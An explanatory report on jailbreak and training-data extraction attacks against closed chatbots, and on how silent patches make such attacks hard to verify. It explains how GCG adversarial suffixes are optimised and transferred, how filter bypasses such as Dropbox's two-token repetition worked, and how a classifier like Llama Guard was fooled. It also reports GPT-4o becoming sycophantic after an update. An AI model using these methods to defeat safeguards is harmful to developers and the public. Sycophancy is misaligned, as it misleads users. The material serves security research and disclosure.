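# How Developers of Closed AI Models Respond to Disclosed Attacks, and What Patching Does to the Evidence

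## Attacks that carry over from open models, and what a developer can change afterwards

AI companies train their chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for help with malware or biological weapons, and usually put further safeguards around the model. A jailbreak is an input that gets the forbidden answer anyway. Many jailbreaks work on only one or a few requests, while a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of them. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the example of "Do Anything Now", a piece of text that early ChatGPT users could add to almost any forbidden question to get an answer.

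When outside researchers report a jailbreak, the developer often changes the system in response. This is good for users, but it makes the report harder to verify, because the system it described may no longer exist by the time someone checks. The difficulty depends on the kind of model.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama models, and run it, inspect it and keep an unchanged copy. The weights are the billions of numbers set during training. A closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, stays on its developer's servers. Outsiders can use it only through a website or a programming interface (API), and the developer can change it at any time.

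### Why researchers attack one model to reach another

In 2023 Andy Zou, Zifan Wang, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson attacked Meta's open chatbot with an adversarial suffix, a string found by automated search and added to the end of a request. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Wang then tried the attack on ChatGPT, a much larger model whose weights were not public, and to the group's surprise it worked. In a transfer attack like this, someone develops the attack on one model, usually with open weights, and then uses it on another.

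Attacks are easier to develop on an open model, mainly because a researcher who has the weights can compute the gradient. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the researcher can calculate how likely the model is to begin a forbidden answer. The gradient shows which small changes to the input would make that answer more likely, and this guides the search for an attack. The API of a closed model returns little besides text, so researchers can't use it to compute the gradient.

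A researcher with enough hardware can also run an open model a million times unnoticed, but each query to a closed model costs money, counts against a limit and leaves a record with the developer. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, even charges for some requests that its filters refuse. Under the billing rules in its *Refusals and fallback*, it bills refusals in its biology category, among others, to "disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale".

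A researcher's copy of the open model also won't change, so a second laboratory can download the same file a year later and repeat the experiment.

Closed models can also be attacked directly. As CNAS notes, they had been difficult to jailbreak because attackers could not see their internal parameters, but in February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute built a method that uses only the model's responses as feedback. Transfer is now one of several routes, but it leaves better evidence than the others because half of the experiment takes place on a model that nobody can alter.

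*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) formally defines transfer using an original model A, a new model B, and a criterion for a successful jailbreak, which might be a human judge or another program. A researcher tunes a prompt until A's output meets the criterion. The prompt transfers if B's output also meets it, even though B may have a different design and different training data. This definition covers one prompt and one pair of models, while a statement like "the attack transfers to ChatGPT" implies much more.

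### Existence, rate and mechanism

A paper on a transfer attack can make three different claims about the closed model, and they don't stand or fall together.

An existence claim is a claim that the attack worked at least once. One record of the exact input, the full output, the model's name, the date and the settings is enough to prove it, preferably with a witness from outside the team. Wang's first success on ChatGPT supported a claim of this kind. If the attack fails a week later, that doesn't make the claim false. The claim can be wrong from the start, though, for instance if the model confidently gave instructions that would never have worked and the researchers counted them as a success.

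A rate claim is about how often an attack works. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test requests on which the attack works, given a stated judge and a stated number of tries. The rate depends on both. If an attack succeeds on 5% of single tries and the tries are independent, a researcher who allows 20 tries per request will report a rate of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, for the same attack on the same model. The number of requests affects how precise the rate is. With 25 successes out of 50, the rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 36% to 64%.

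An ordinary software bug is mostly either present or absent, whereas an attack on a model succeeds at some rate. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) lists the need to meet thresholds of statistical validity among the key ways machine learning problems differ from ordinary software flaws. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on systems for reporting AI flaws, makes the related point that models have no distinct exploited and non-exploited states. A fix may therefore only lower an attack's success rate, without bringing it to zero. That rate also applies only to one particular target, so once the developer changes the target, nobody outside the company can measure the old rate again.

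A high success rate doesn't show why an attack works, since several explanations would predict it. To support a claim about mechanism, a researcher has to find something measurable that predicts where the attack will succeed and then, ideally, change it and see whether the success rate changes. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) did both in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They found that a jailbreak's transfer from a source model to a target model depends on how strong it is on the source and how similarly the two models represent the same text internally. They then trained the source model to imitate the target, using only the target's answers to harmless prompts, and attacks developed on the imitator transferred better.

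Angell and colleagues take this to suggest that jailbreaks exploit a fundamental flaw in how models represent text, not merely gaps in safety training. Their experiment provides good evidence that similar models share weaknesses, but concluding from this that the representations themselves are flawed requires more inference.

Outsiders can't inspect a closed model's internals, so they test their explanation of an attack on open models and infer that it also holds for the closed one. They can still repeat the test whatever the developer changes later, but the inference is reliable only to the extent that the models are similar.

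### Where the developer can act

After a report, a developer can intervene in six places, and outsiders can notice some of these changes far more easily than others.

| What the developer changes | What an outside user sees | Does the model's name change? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, through further training | Different answers, sometimes on unrelated topics too | Varies: a new ID on Anthropic's API, often the same name in ChatGPT |
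| The system prompt, hidden instructions that come before every conversation | A different tone or new refusals, without notice | No |
| Filters and safety classifiers | A block notice, an answer from another model, or a worse answer with no explanation | No |
| Interface parameters | An error or a missing field | No |
| The user's account | Loss of access for that user, nothing for anyone else | No |
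| Availability of the whole model | Failed requests, or a replacement model | The name disappears, and sometimes returns |

The clearest public record of a developer changing both a model's weights and its system prompt comes from an episode unrelated to jailbreaks. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and found that the update had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version finished rolling out on a Friday. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. Within a week, the name GPT-4o had referred to the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a revised prompt, and the old weights again. By OpenAI's count, it had made five major updates to the model in ChatGPT since May 2024, and it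 conceded that it had not proactively announced the April one.

Outsiders had little evidence of what had changed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the updated GPT-4o's system prompt, and had compared it with the prompt used after the rollback, but such a leak is much weaker evidence than a change log would be.

Programmers who use an API can ask for a snapshot, a named version of a model that the developer promises to hold fixed. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind a model ID never change and that new weights get a new ID. But the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks each word from the model's probabilities, can all change while the ID stays the same. Anthropic tells customers that if a stable model starts to behave differently, such a change is the most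 likely cause.

Some model names don't refer to a fixed snapshot. In OpenAI's *Changelog*, gpt-5.6 is an alias that routes requests to gpt-5.6-sol, and a developer can redirect an alias to a different model. A researcher who records only the alias has not recorded which model gave the answer.

A safety classifier is a separate, smaller model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. It suits a developer who needs to respond quickly, because the main model can stay as it is. In June 2026, Anthropic took its model Claude Fable 5 offline after a US government order that followed a reported jailbreak. It brought the model back on July 1 under the same name, with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

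The developer decides what the user sees when a classifier intervenes. When a classifier blocks an API request to Fable 5, Anthropic returns a refusal marker, usually with a policy category such as "cyber" or "bio". If another model then takes over the request, the response names that model. If the user has turned on automatic fallback on Anthropic's servers, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the substitute model for about an hour. During that time, a careless tester repeating an old attack could be testing the substitute instead of Fable 5.

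Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that silently downgraded some requests about advanced AI development, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page safety document, but AI researchers objected, and within days the company apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, while an invisible one can be narrower and ship sooner. Anthropic was not responding to a jailbreak report, but the episode shows that a developer can weaken answers without telling users and can have a practical reason to do so. To an outside tester, the weakened answers could look just like the result of an attack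 that doesn't work very well.

Removing an interface feature is much harder to hide, because programs that relied on the feature break. Banning an account stops one person but leaves the attack working for everyone else. The banned person also can no longer check whether anything else has changed.

Developers often withdraw models for reasons unrelated to attacks. OpenAI's *Deprecations* is a running list of shutdown dates and recommended replacements. On June 2, 2026, OpenAI told developers that it would remove several older image models from the API on December 1. Once those models are removed, researchers can no longer check published attacks on them.

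### Silent patches, in software and in hosted models

A silent patch is an unannounced and undocumented change by the developer that stops a reported attack. The term comes from software security. Rapid7 (2022), a security company, described an old pattern in which researchers reported a bug, got no reply, and later found that their demonstration had stopped working. Vendors kept quiet mainly because explaining the fix would also help attackers.

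Software security developed an alternative called coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the developer first and publishes after an agreed or customary delay, often 90 days. The flaw normally also gets a public number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), each record must name at least one affected product, give the type or cause of the flaw where known, and link to a public reference. It should also list the fixed versions. Version numbers let other people check the report later. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates such reports, warns that when vendors fix a flaw without issuing a new version number, it becomes much harder to tell affected systems from safe ones.

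Even a silent patch to ordinary software leaves evidence. In SecurityWeek's *Silent Patches Don't Stop Attackers*, Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE board, points out that anyone with a debugger and a disassembler can compare the old program with the new one and work out what changed. The old program also still has the bug, so a sceptic can install it and run the attack to see whether it works.

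Users of a hosted model can't examine either side of that comparison. The developer keeps the weights, prompt and classifiers on its own servers both before and after the fix, and users receive only the model's answers.

There is usually no public record either. Cloud companies used to not disclose flaws they had fixed on their own servers, reasoning that customers had nothing to install. Microsoft dropped this practice for critical flaws with *Toward greater transparency* (2024), and SecurityWeek reported the same change at Google Cloud. Even this change mostly leaves out jailbreaks. OpenAI (2025) explicitly excludes them from its CVE policy, and it generally reserves no CVE numbers for server-side issues. The CVE Program forbids its members to decide a case solely on the basis that the technology is AI. But it also advises them that a way around "inherently imperfect detection" should not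 normally count as a vulnerability, and that phrase fairly describes a safety classifier.

Public records of jailbreaks occasionally appear. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists the affected services by brand, such as ChatGPT and Claude, without version numbers. In the solutions section, CERT/CC wrote that various vendors "have altered services to prevent the jailbreak", but did not specify which vendors, when, or how.

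Some companies keep old copies of their closed models. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so in principle someone could rerun a 2026 attack on the same weights ten years later. They would need Anthropic's cooperation, as well as the system prompt and classifiers in use on the day of the original test.

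## Adversarial suffixes: from Vicuna to ChatGPT, Bard and Claude in 2023

The suffix attack that Wang tried on ChatGPT in 2023 is one of the best documented transfer attacks, but the companies' response to it is much less clear. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues developed the strings for their transfer tests mainly on Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot based on Meta's LLaMA and trained on ChatGPT's answers. They then added the same strings to forbidden requests and sent those requests to closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

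### How the search worked

Once a chatbot has begun to agree to a request, it usually goes on to fulfil it. Zou and colleagues therefore didn't need to specify the forbidden answer. They looked for a suffix that would make the model open its reply by agreeing and restating the request. Let x be the request, s the suffix, and y₁ to yₙ the tokens (words or parts of words) of that opening. The aim is to make this loss as small as possible:

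L(s) = −[log p(y₁ | x, s) + log p(y₂ | x, s, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, s, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here p is the probability that the open model assigns to the next token. When the loss is low, the model is likely to start its reply by agreeing.

Text is awkward to optimise because a token can't change by a small amount, as a pixel can. The gradient still roughly indicates which replacement tokens might help. At each step, the program uses it to make a shortlist of single-token swaps, runs the model on a random sample of them, and keeps the swap with the lowest loss. The group called this method Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It differs only slightly from an older method, AutoPrompt, which picks one position in advance and tries replacements only there. Even so, on requests that the search had not used, a GCG suffix worked on Llama 2 84% of the time, against 35% for AutoPrompt.

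To make one suffix work for many requests, the group added up the loss over 25 forbidden requests and several open models. They produced two suffixes using two sizes of Vicuna, and a third using those models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open chatbot. In the run with four models, transfer to other models improved during the first half and then got worse, even though the loss on the four models had not risen. The search had probably started to exploit quirks of those four models.

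### Success rates on the closed models

The group tested the strings on 388 forbidden requests:

| What they sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With the better of the two Vicuna strings | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| With the Vicuna and Guanaco string | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
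| With three strings joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Success if any of the four strings works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The "Claude 1" here was Claude Instant, a smaller model. Bard ran on Google's PaLM 2 at the time. The paper includes a screenshot of a successful attack on Bard itself but no success rate.

The highest rates are all in the last row, where the group tried the three short strings and the joined one on each request and counted a success if any of them worked. This is a fair measure of what a patient attacker could achieve, but no single string worked that often. On GPT-4, the best one worked on 34.5% of requests. If the strings in the middle three rows had succeeded independently, at least one would have worked on about 65% of requests to GPT-4. The actual figure was 46.9%, even with a fourth string, so the strings tended to fail on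 the same requests.

PaLM 2 also had more chances to produce a harmful answer. Its settings made the answers partly random, so the group checked eight answers for each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful. The GPT and Claude models ran on settings meant to give the same answer every time. The 66.0% for PaLM 2 therefore reflects up to 32 answers per request and isn't directly comparable with the 46.9% for GPT-4.

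The paper also reports its results inconsistently. The introduction gives success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a later passage gives 87.9% and 53.6%, and the table gives 86.6% and 46.9%. Popular Science's *Researchers found a command that could ‘jailbreak’ chatbots like Bard and GPT* repeated the 87.9% and 53.6% figures, but described them as the chance that a string would transfer if it worked on both Vicuna models. The group was counting requests, not strings. The differences between the figures are small, but only the group's original records could show which are right.

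### Why GPT models were hit harder than Claude

Zou and colleagues guess that Vicuna's training explains much of the gap. Vicuna was trained on GPT-3.5's answers, so it is in some sense a copy of that model, and attacks on image classifiers were already known to transfer better between a model and its copies than between unrelated models. The group suggested making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether the attack would then work better on those two models. In the 2025 experiment by Angell and colleagues, attacks transferred better after the source model had learned to imitate the target. This supports the general idea but doesn't show how much of the 2023 gap came from Vicuna's training.

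Similarity to ChatGPT can't be the whole explanation, though. Google developed PaLM 2 separately, yet a string found using Vicuna alone worked on 31.7% of requests to it, up from zero without the string. Adding Guanaco to the search raised the rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%, while Claude 2 stayed below 2%. Similarity to ChatGPT doesn't obviously explain why two models from the same company differed so much.

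The group's other guess is that a filter may have lowered the attack's measured success rate. Claude's chat website, unlike its API, appeared to screen requests before the model saw them. If so, part of Claude's apparent resistance came from a filter that Anthropic could change without changing the model. The filter also seemed easy to avoid. In the paper's Claude 2 example, the researchers first played a word game with the chatbot to replace key terms in the request. The example shows that a suffix and some human effort could jailbreak Claude 2, but not that the suffix could do it alone.

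In a talk that December, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Kolter (2023) said "we actually don't know" why the attacks transfer. Kolter thought the most likely cause was that all these models learn from much the same text, so they pick up the same patterns, including some that mean nothing to people. This is plausible, but the group hadn't tested it.

### What the companies said, and what stopped working

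Before publishing, the researchers shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Metz (2023) reported in the New York Times that they told OpenAI, Google and Anthropic "earlier in the week", so those companies had days to respond rather than the 90 days common in software security. The researchers published some strings, withheld others, and predicted that the published examples would "likely cease to function".

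At least one of the published strings still worked on publication day, July 27. Willison, in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, reported trying it on ChatGPT and getting the result described in the paper. This was a useful check by someone outside the team while such a check was still possible.

The companies gave the press rather general replies:

- OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told Metz that the company appreciated the disclosure and was consistently working to make its models more robust. In a longer statement to WIRED, Wong mentioned "a general and agile way to fix model weaknesses" that new attacks reveal.
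- Google's spokesman, Elijah Lawal, said that Google had built important guardrails into Bard and would keep improving them. A fuller reply appears in SC Magazine's *Researchers find universal jailbreak prompts for multiple AI chat models*, where Google mentions a Bard Safety Classifier that it was continuing to fine-tune, and a team that looks for new ways around Bard's rules.
- Anthropic's Michael Sellitto said that the company was experimenting with stronger guardrails in the base model and investigating "additional layers of defense". Sellitto also told Metz that there was more work to be done.

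In *A New Attack Impacts ChatGPT*, the WIRED article of August 1, Knight (2023) wrote that each company had introduced blocks against the exploits in the paper but had not worked out how to stop such attacks in general. Knight doesn't say who confirmed the blocks or how they worked, and none of the statements above confirms that a company had blocked the published strings. Kolter also sent Knight new strings that worked on both ChatGPT and Bard, and said, "We have thousands of these."

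Other outlets add little. Popular Science wrote that many of the examples had stopped working because of the disclosure, but described no test of its own. SC Magazine wrote only that many of the methods "may now be closed off".

Kolter gave a more specific account in December, much of it guesswork. Kolter didn't think any company had done more than add a regex, a simple text-matching rule, to catch the exact string in the press coverage. Any company that added one probably did so because so many people kept sending that string.

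ChatGPT also underwent a broader change about two months before the talk, when the group's attacks stopped working on it. The chatbot would start to answer, then break off and refuse. Kolter took this as a sign that OpenAI had added a moderation model, and believed the company later removed it because it interfered with normal use, but admitted to having no confirmation. By the time of the talk, suffixes worked on ChatGPT again, and Kolter demonstrated one live on GPT-3.5. It worked on the first attempt, though Kolter had warned the audience that it worked only about half the time.

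There is good evidence that the companies knew about the attack before publication, that a published string worked on July 27, and that other strings worked on ChatGPT afterwards. The companies quite likely blocked the published strings, since Knight and Kolter both thought so and it would have been easy. But we can only infer what they changed, and when, from how the chatbots behaved. Anthropic disclosed far more in 2026, when it announced a new classifier for Fable 5 and gave a block rate.

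### The JailbreakBench re-test

The following year, a different team published a before-and-after comparison in *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024). The team set up a public archive of jailbreak prompts and answers, partly because other papers withheld their prompts or depended on commercial APIs that kept changing. They used GCG to find a separate suffix for each of 100 forbidden requests, then sent the prompts to OpenAI's models. The attack worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 4% to GPT-4. An appendix reports that once the team released the prompts, the success rate on GPT models had dropped to about 5%, "likely due to safety patches". It gives the evaluation date as June 5, 2024.

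Almost all of the fall was on GPT-3.5, from 47% to about 5%, because GPT-4 was already at 4%. The 86.6% in the 2023 paper isn't comparable with these figures, because JailbreakBench used different requests and a different judge, and tried one string per request instead of four. In an early version of the JailbreakBench paper, Chao and colleagues attributed their lower GCG rates mainly to harder requests and a more conservative judge. Much of the difference between 86.6% and 47% may therefore have nothing to do with patching.

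Chao and colleagues say only that a patch was "likely". They had sent their prompts to leading AI companies before publishing, so OpenAI had the prompts and a reason to block them. But they cite no confirmation from OpenAI, and a success rate can fall for other reasons. They also thought OpenAI had "likely" patched a popular hand-written jailbreak, which failed on every request to the GPT models.

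The date is also uncertain. The early version has nearly the same sentence about a fall to about 5%, but it gives the date as March 18, 2024, and the starting rates as 34% for GPT-3.5 and 1% for GPT-4. The June date may therefore be when the team first ran the attack, not when they reran it.

The early version also identifies the GPT-3.5 model as a dated snapshot, GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106. The team doesn't say whether it used that snapshot both times. If it did, something changed while the model's name stayed the same, which would fit a new filter.

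Of the three kinds of claim in the 2023 paper, the existence claim has the best support. The group recorded successes on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, and Willison got the ChatGPT result independently. The rate claims are now only a record of what one team measured in 2023. JailbreakBench neither confirms nor refutes them, since it measured something else. The paper offered only guesses about why the strings transferred, and patching ChatGPT didn't settle whether those guesses were right.

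### Newer strings and newer models

Later tests suggest that GPT-3.5 stayed vulnerable to new suffixes, whatever happened to the old ones. *TAO-Attack* (2026) used the 2023 method with an improved search and found a single suffix, optimized on Vicuna, that worked on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two of Google's Gemini models were low.

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested GCG on the same 100 requests as JailbreakBench and reached 99% on GPT-3.5. That result is less dramatic than it sounds, because they allowed up to 15 tries per request, and the plain requests worked 56% of the time with the same number of tries. But the extra tries can't explain all of the difference from JailbreakBench's 5%. If each independent try had a 5% chance of success, 15 tries would succeed only about 54% of the time. Reaching 99% requires a chance of about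 26% per try. The two papers used different judges, which could explain some of the rest, but the simplest reading is that the earlier fall reflected protection against particular strings.

The plain suffix attack does much worse on newer models. Luo and Han found that GCG worked on 15% of requests to GPT-4o, compared with 7% without the suffix. On Claude Sonnet 4, the rates were 2% with the suffix and 5% without it, so the suffix didn't help. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), a paper about a different kind of jailbreak, reports a 0% success rate for transferred GCG on GPT-5.

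Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, also found poor transfer for prompt injections against AI agents. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, and succeeds if the agent carries them out. Strings developed on small open models such as Qwen3-4B did not transfer to GPT-5.

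This doesn't clearly show that the closed models have become robust. GCG succeeded only 24.1% of the time even on Qwen3-4B, its source model, and an attack that is weak on its source model is less likely to work on others. Hofer and colleagues attribute the low rate to GCG's search, which was unstable with a reasonable amount of computing power. The tests also included no closed models released after 2025.

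Other suffix attacks have done better. Luo and Han tested one that combines a written template with an automatically found suffix, and it worked on 44% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 2% for GCG. *SALSA* (2026) trained a generator on suffixes from open models, and its output still transferred to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which the paper attributes to a structure that successful suffixes share. These results suggest that developers have not defeated suffix attacks as a class.

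It is unclear how much safety classifiers contributed to the low rates, but there is some evidence that a filter can stop more than known strings. GCG suffixes look like gibberish, so Chao and colleagues tried a filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns very low probability. In the early version of their paper, it cut GCG's success rate on GPT-3.5 from 34% to 1% without a list of known strings. But nobody had designed those suffixes to get past the filter, and Chao and colleagues warn that such tests give only a lower bound on what an attacker could do. On Vicuna, the same filter reduced the success rate of an attack written in ordinary English only from 82% to 81%.

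*LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) does credit an external detection layer with blocking harmful answers from GPT-5. In many tests, the model seemed to begin a harmful answer before something else cut it off and returned a refusal. However, the researchers could only infer this layer from outside, and they were testing the paper's own attack, which uses meaningful text, so the result doesn't show what stopped the GCG strings. Safety training or a classifier could have blocked those strings, or they may have transferred badly.

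Zou and colleagues were sceptical of filters from the start, because attackers had beaten every such detector in image recognition by attacking the detector and the model together. Kolter gave a text example in his December talk: the group ran GCG on Llama Guard, Meta's model for moderating chatbot conversations, the day it was released, and found a string that made it label harmful requests as safe. The group could compute Llama Guard's gradient because its weights are open, and Kolter acknowledged that attacking a closed filter is much harder.

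## Memorised training data: a banned request in 2023 and extracted books in 2026

A language model learns by predicting the next token across an enormous amount of text, and it stores some passages word for word, which researchers call memorisation. In an extraction attack, someone gets the model to output this stored text, which can include people's phone numbers or chapters of copyrighted novels. Companies try to stop their chatbots from outputting such passages.

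A patch can do less against extraction than against an ordinary jailbreak. The developer can block the prompt that extracted a passage, but the passage stays in the model's weights as long as the developer keeps using them.

### Checking the method on open models

The hard part of an extraction attack is showing that the output is training data, since a language model can also invent a convincing email address. OpenAI doesn't publish ChatGPT's training data, so *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) began with nine open models from the GPT-Neo, Pythia and RedPajama families, whose makers had released the training data as well as the weights.

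They prompted each model with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia until it had produced a billion tokens, then searched its training data for exact copies of the output. Short phrases recur by chance, so they set a minimum length for a match. News articles written after the training data was collected shared no passage longer than 25 tokens with it, apart from direct quotations. They doubled this to be safe and counted only matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words.

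By this rule, between 0.16% and 1.44% of the tokens from the open models belonged to copied passages, and each model produced over 365,000 different copied 50-token sequences. Earlier researchers had confirmed only about 600 memorised examples from GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, because they had to check each one by hand with web searches. Their attack had apparently worked far better than those checks could show.

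To stand in for secret training data, the team combined four public datasets into nine terabytes of web text. If a model outputs a 50-token sequence that also appears in this collection, that sequence was almost certainly in its training data. The lack of a match is much weaker evidence that it wasn't, since the company may have trained on text missing from the collection. When the team later searched the web by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs, they found 150, while the collection contained only 70, so the team's counts for ChatGPT are probably too low.

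### Over 10,000 passages for $200

The team first prompted gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, with random snippets, and only 0.02% of 50 million output tokens belonged to copied passages. The figure was 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a similar OpenAI model without the conversational training. The difference suggested that conversational training had hidden the memorised text without removing it.

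On July 11, 2023, while working on a different paper, Milad Nasr noticed that ChatGPT behaved strangely when a prompt contained a repeated word. If a user asked it to repeat one word forever, it did so a few hundred times and then produced unrelated text. The team called this divergence. Much of the text was nonsense, but on July 31 the team compared it with the web collection, found that some of it matched exactly, and realised that it was training data. Other people noticed the same behaviour in early August but didn't realise this.

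Nasr and colleagues spent $200 on queries and recovered over 10,000 different memorised passages, the longest more than 4,000 characters. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as phone numbers and email addresses. An updated version of the paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports 27,171 passages for the same $200.

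The total amount of text ChatGPT had memorised is harder to estimate. A standard method, the Good–Turing estimator, puts the probability that the next item will be new at roughly n₁/N, where N is the number of items seen so far and n₁ is the number seen exactly once. Over 93% of the passages had appeared only once, so ChatGPT had probably not yet produced most of the text it had memorised. The method gave a lower bound of 1.5 million 50-token sequences, but the team had too few samples to trust that figure. A comparison with GPT-Neo suggested hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text. This estimate assumes that ChatGPT would have kept producing new passages much as GPT-Neo did, so it is far less certain than the count of 10,000 passages the team recovered.

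Unlike the adversarial suffixes, this attack didn't come from an open model. In the 2025 paper, Nasr and colleagues report that all 12 open models they tested also diverged, but almost never output training data. LLaMA 65B did so in less than 0.14% of cases. The open models did give the team a way to check ChatGPT's answers.

The team could only speculate about why repetition worked. During training, a marker separates one document from the next, and the model learns to ignore everything before it. In LLaMA 7B, the internal representation of a repeated token came to resemble that of the marker that opens a new text. Perhaps ChatGPT also behaved as though a new document had begun. But LLaMA 7B didn't output training data when it diverged, so this may explain why ChatGPT diverged but not why it then output training data.

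### The warning about terms of service

The team sent OpenAI a draft on August 30, waited the customary 90 days and published on November 28. In the paper, the team thanks OpenAI for its "collaboration in mitigating the vulnerability" but doesn't describe what OpenAI did. OpenAI did not immediately respond to questions from the trade publication Dark Reading, according to its article *Simple Hacking Technique Can Extract ChatGPT Training Data*.

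However, 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever'* soon reported that ChatGPT had begun flagging such requests as a violation of its terms of service and content policy. The week after the paper came out, Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* described a similar test, in which the chatbot warned that the request "may violate our content policy or terms of service". Neowin found no explicit ban in the terms.

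The reports show that ChatGPT had begun to respond to the request with an objection citing OpenAI's terms, so it is a little misleading to say that OpenAI had banned the request. Mezha.Media adds that ChatGPT 3.5 would still repeat a word several dozen times before an error message appeared. This suggests that the model still complied and a separate filter interrupted it, much as Kolter suspected when ChatGPT began to break off its answers to suffix attacks.

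A warning is easier to notice than a silent patch, but the people who saw this one couldn't tell what triggered the filter or whether a slightly different request would get past it.

### Dropbox finds a gap in the filter

The file-storage company Dropbox used OpenAI's models in its products and had been studying repeated text since April 2023. According to *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024), the company's security researchers found that on January 4, 2024, after OpenAI's first fix, the API refused a prompt that repeated a single token many times. It isn't clear when OpenAI added this filter, because Breitenbach and Wood write in one place that it came after the November paper and in another that it was in place by the time that paper came out.

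The filter closely matched the published attack. Nasr and colleagues had reported that the attack caused divergence only when the repeated word was a single token. The Dropbox team repeated two-token strings instead, and the filter let them through. On January 8, GPT-3.5 answered one such prompt with text from the documentation of jq, a programming tool. The next day, GPT-4 answered another with verses from the Book of Genesis, very close to the wording of a 2016 translation.

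The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Nasr and colleagues mostly asked the model to produce the repetitions, while the Dropbox team put thousands of repetitions into the prompt itself. When the Dropbox team asked GPT-4 to repeat a two-token phrase forever, the model produced over 10,700 tokens of it, which fits the earlier paper's results. Nasr and colleagues may well have been right about the requests they tried, but their result was too narrow to build a filter on.

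Dropbox's evidence is weaker than the original paper's. The four matching stretches of jq documentation were 11, 43, 21 and 37 tokens long, so none met the 50-token standard. Breitenbach and Wood added them together and described the total as over 100 sequential tokens, which isn't quite accurate. Still, a model is very unlikely to produce four nearly exact sentences from the same web page by coincidence, and OpenAI confirmed that both the GPT-3.5 and the GPT-4 results were training data extraction. The Genesis passage didn't appear every time. Dropbox therefore showed that the attack worked on both models, but not how often it worked.

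The timing of the second fix is unusually clear. Dropbox reported its results on January 24, and OpenAI asked for 90 days before publication. By January 29, the API was refusing the same two-token string that had worked on January 8. OpenAI then let Dropbox publish before the 90 days were up. An outside team therefore had dated tests of the same string from before and after a patch, and the developer's confirmation that the problem was real. None of the companies' responses to the suffix attack were documented this well.

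### Patching an exploit and fixing a vulnerability

*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the blog post published on the same day as the 2023 paper, warned that this might happen. The post distinguishes an exploit from the vulnerability it uses. The exploit was the request to repeat a word. The vulnerabilities were that ChatGPT had memorised a lot of its training data and could be pushed out of its usual behaviour. OpenAI could stop the exploit with a simple filter or by training the model to refuse, but neither would remove the memorised text.

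They compared this to a firewall that drops any web request containing a particular database command. The firewall stops one attack, but the program behind it still mishandles what users type, and an attacker can look for another way to exploit that flaw.

Dropbox's result fits this distinction but is a weak test of it, because repeating two tokens is so similar to repeating one. The fine-tuning attack in the 2025 paper is better evidence. Fine-tuning, which OpenAI sells through its API, means training an existing model further on new examples. Nasr and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,000 passages they had already extracted, so that it would continue a piece of text instead of replying to it. They then counted only memorised text outside those 1,000 passages.

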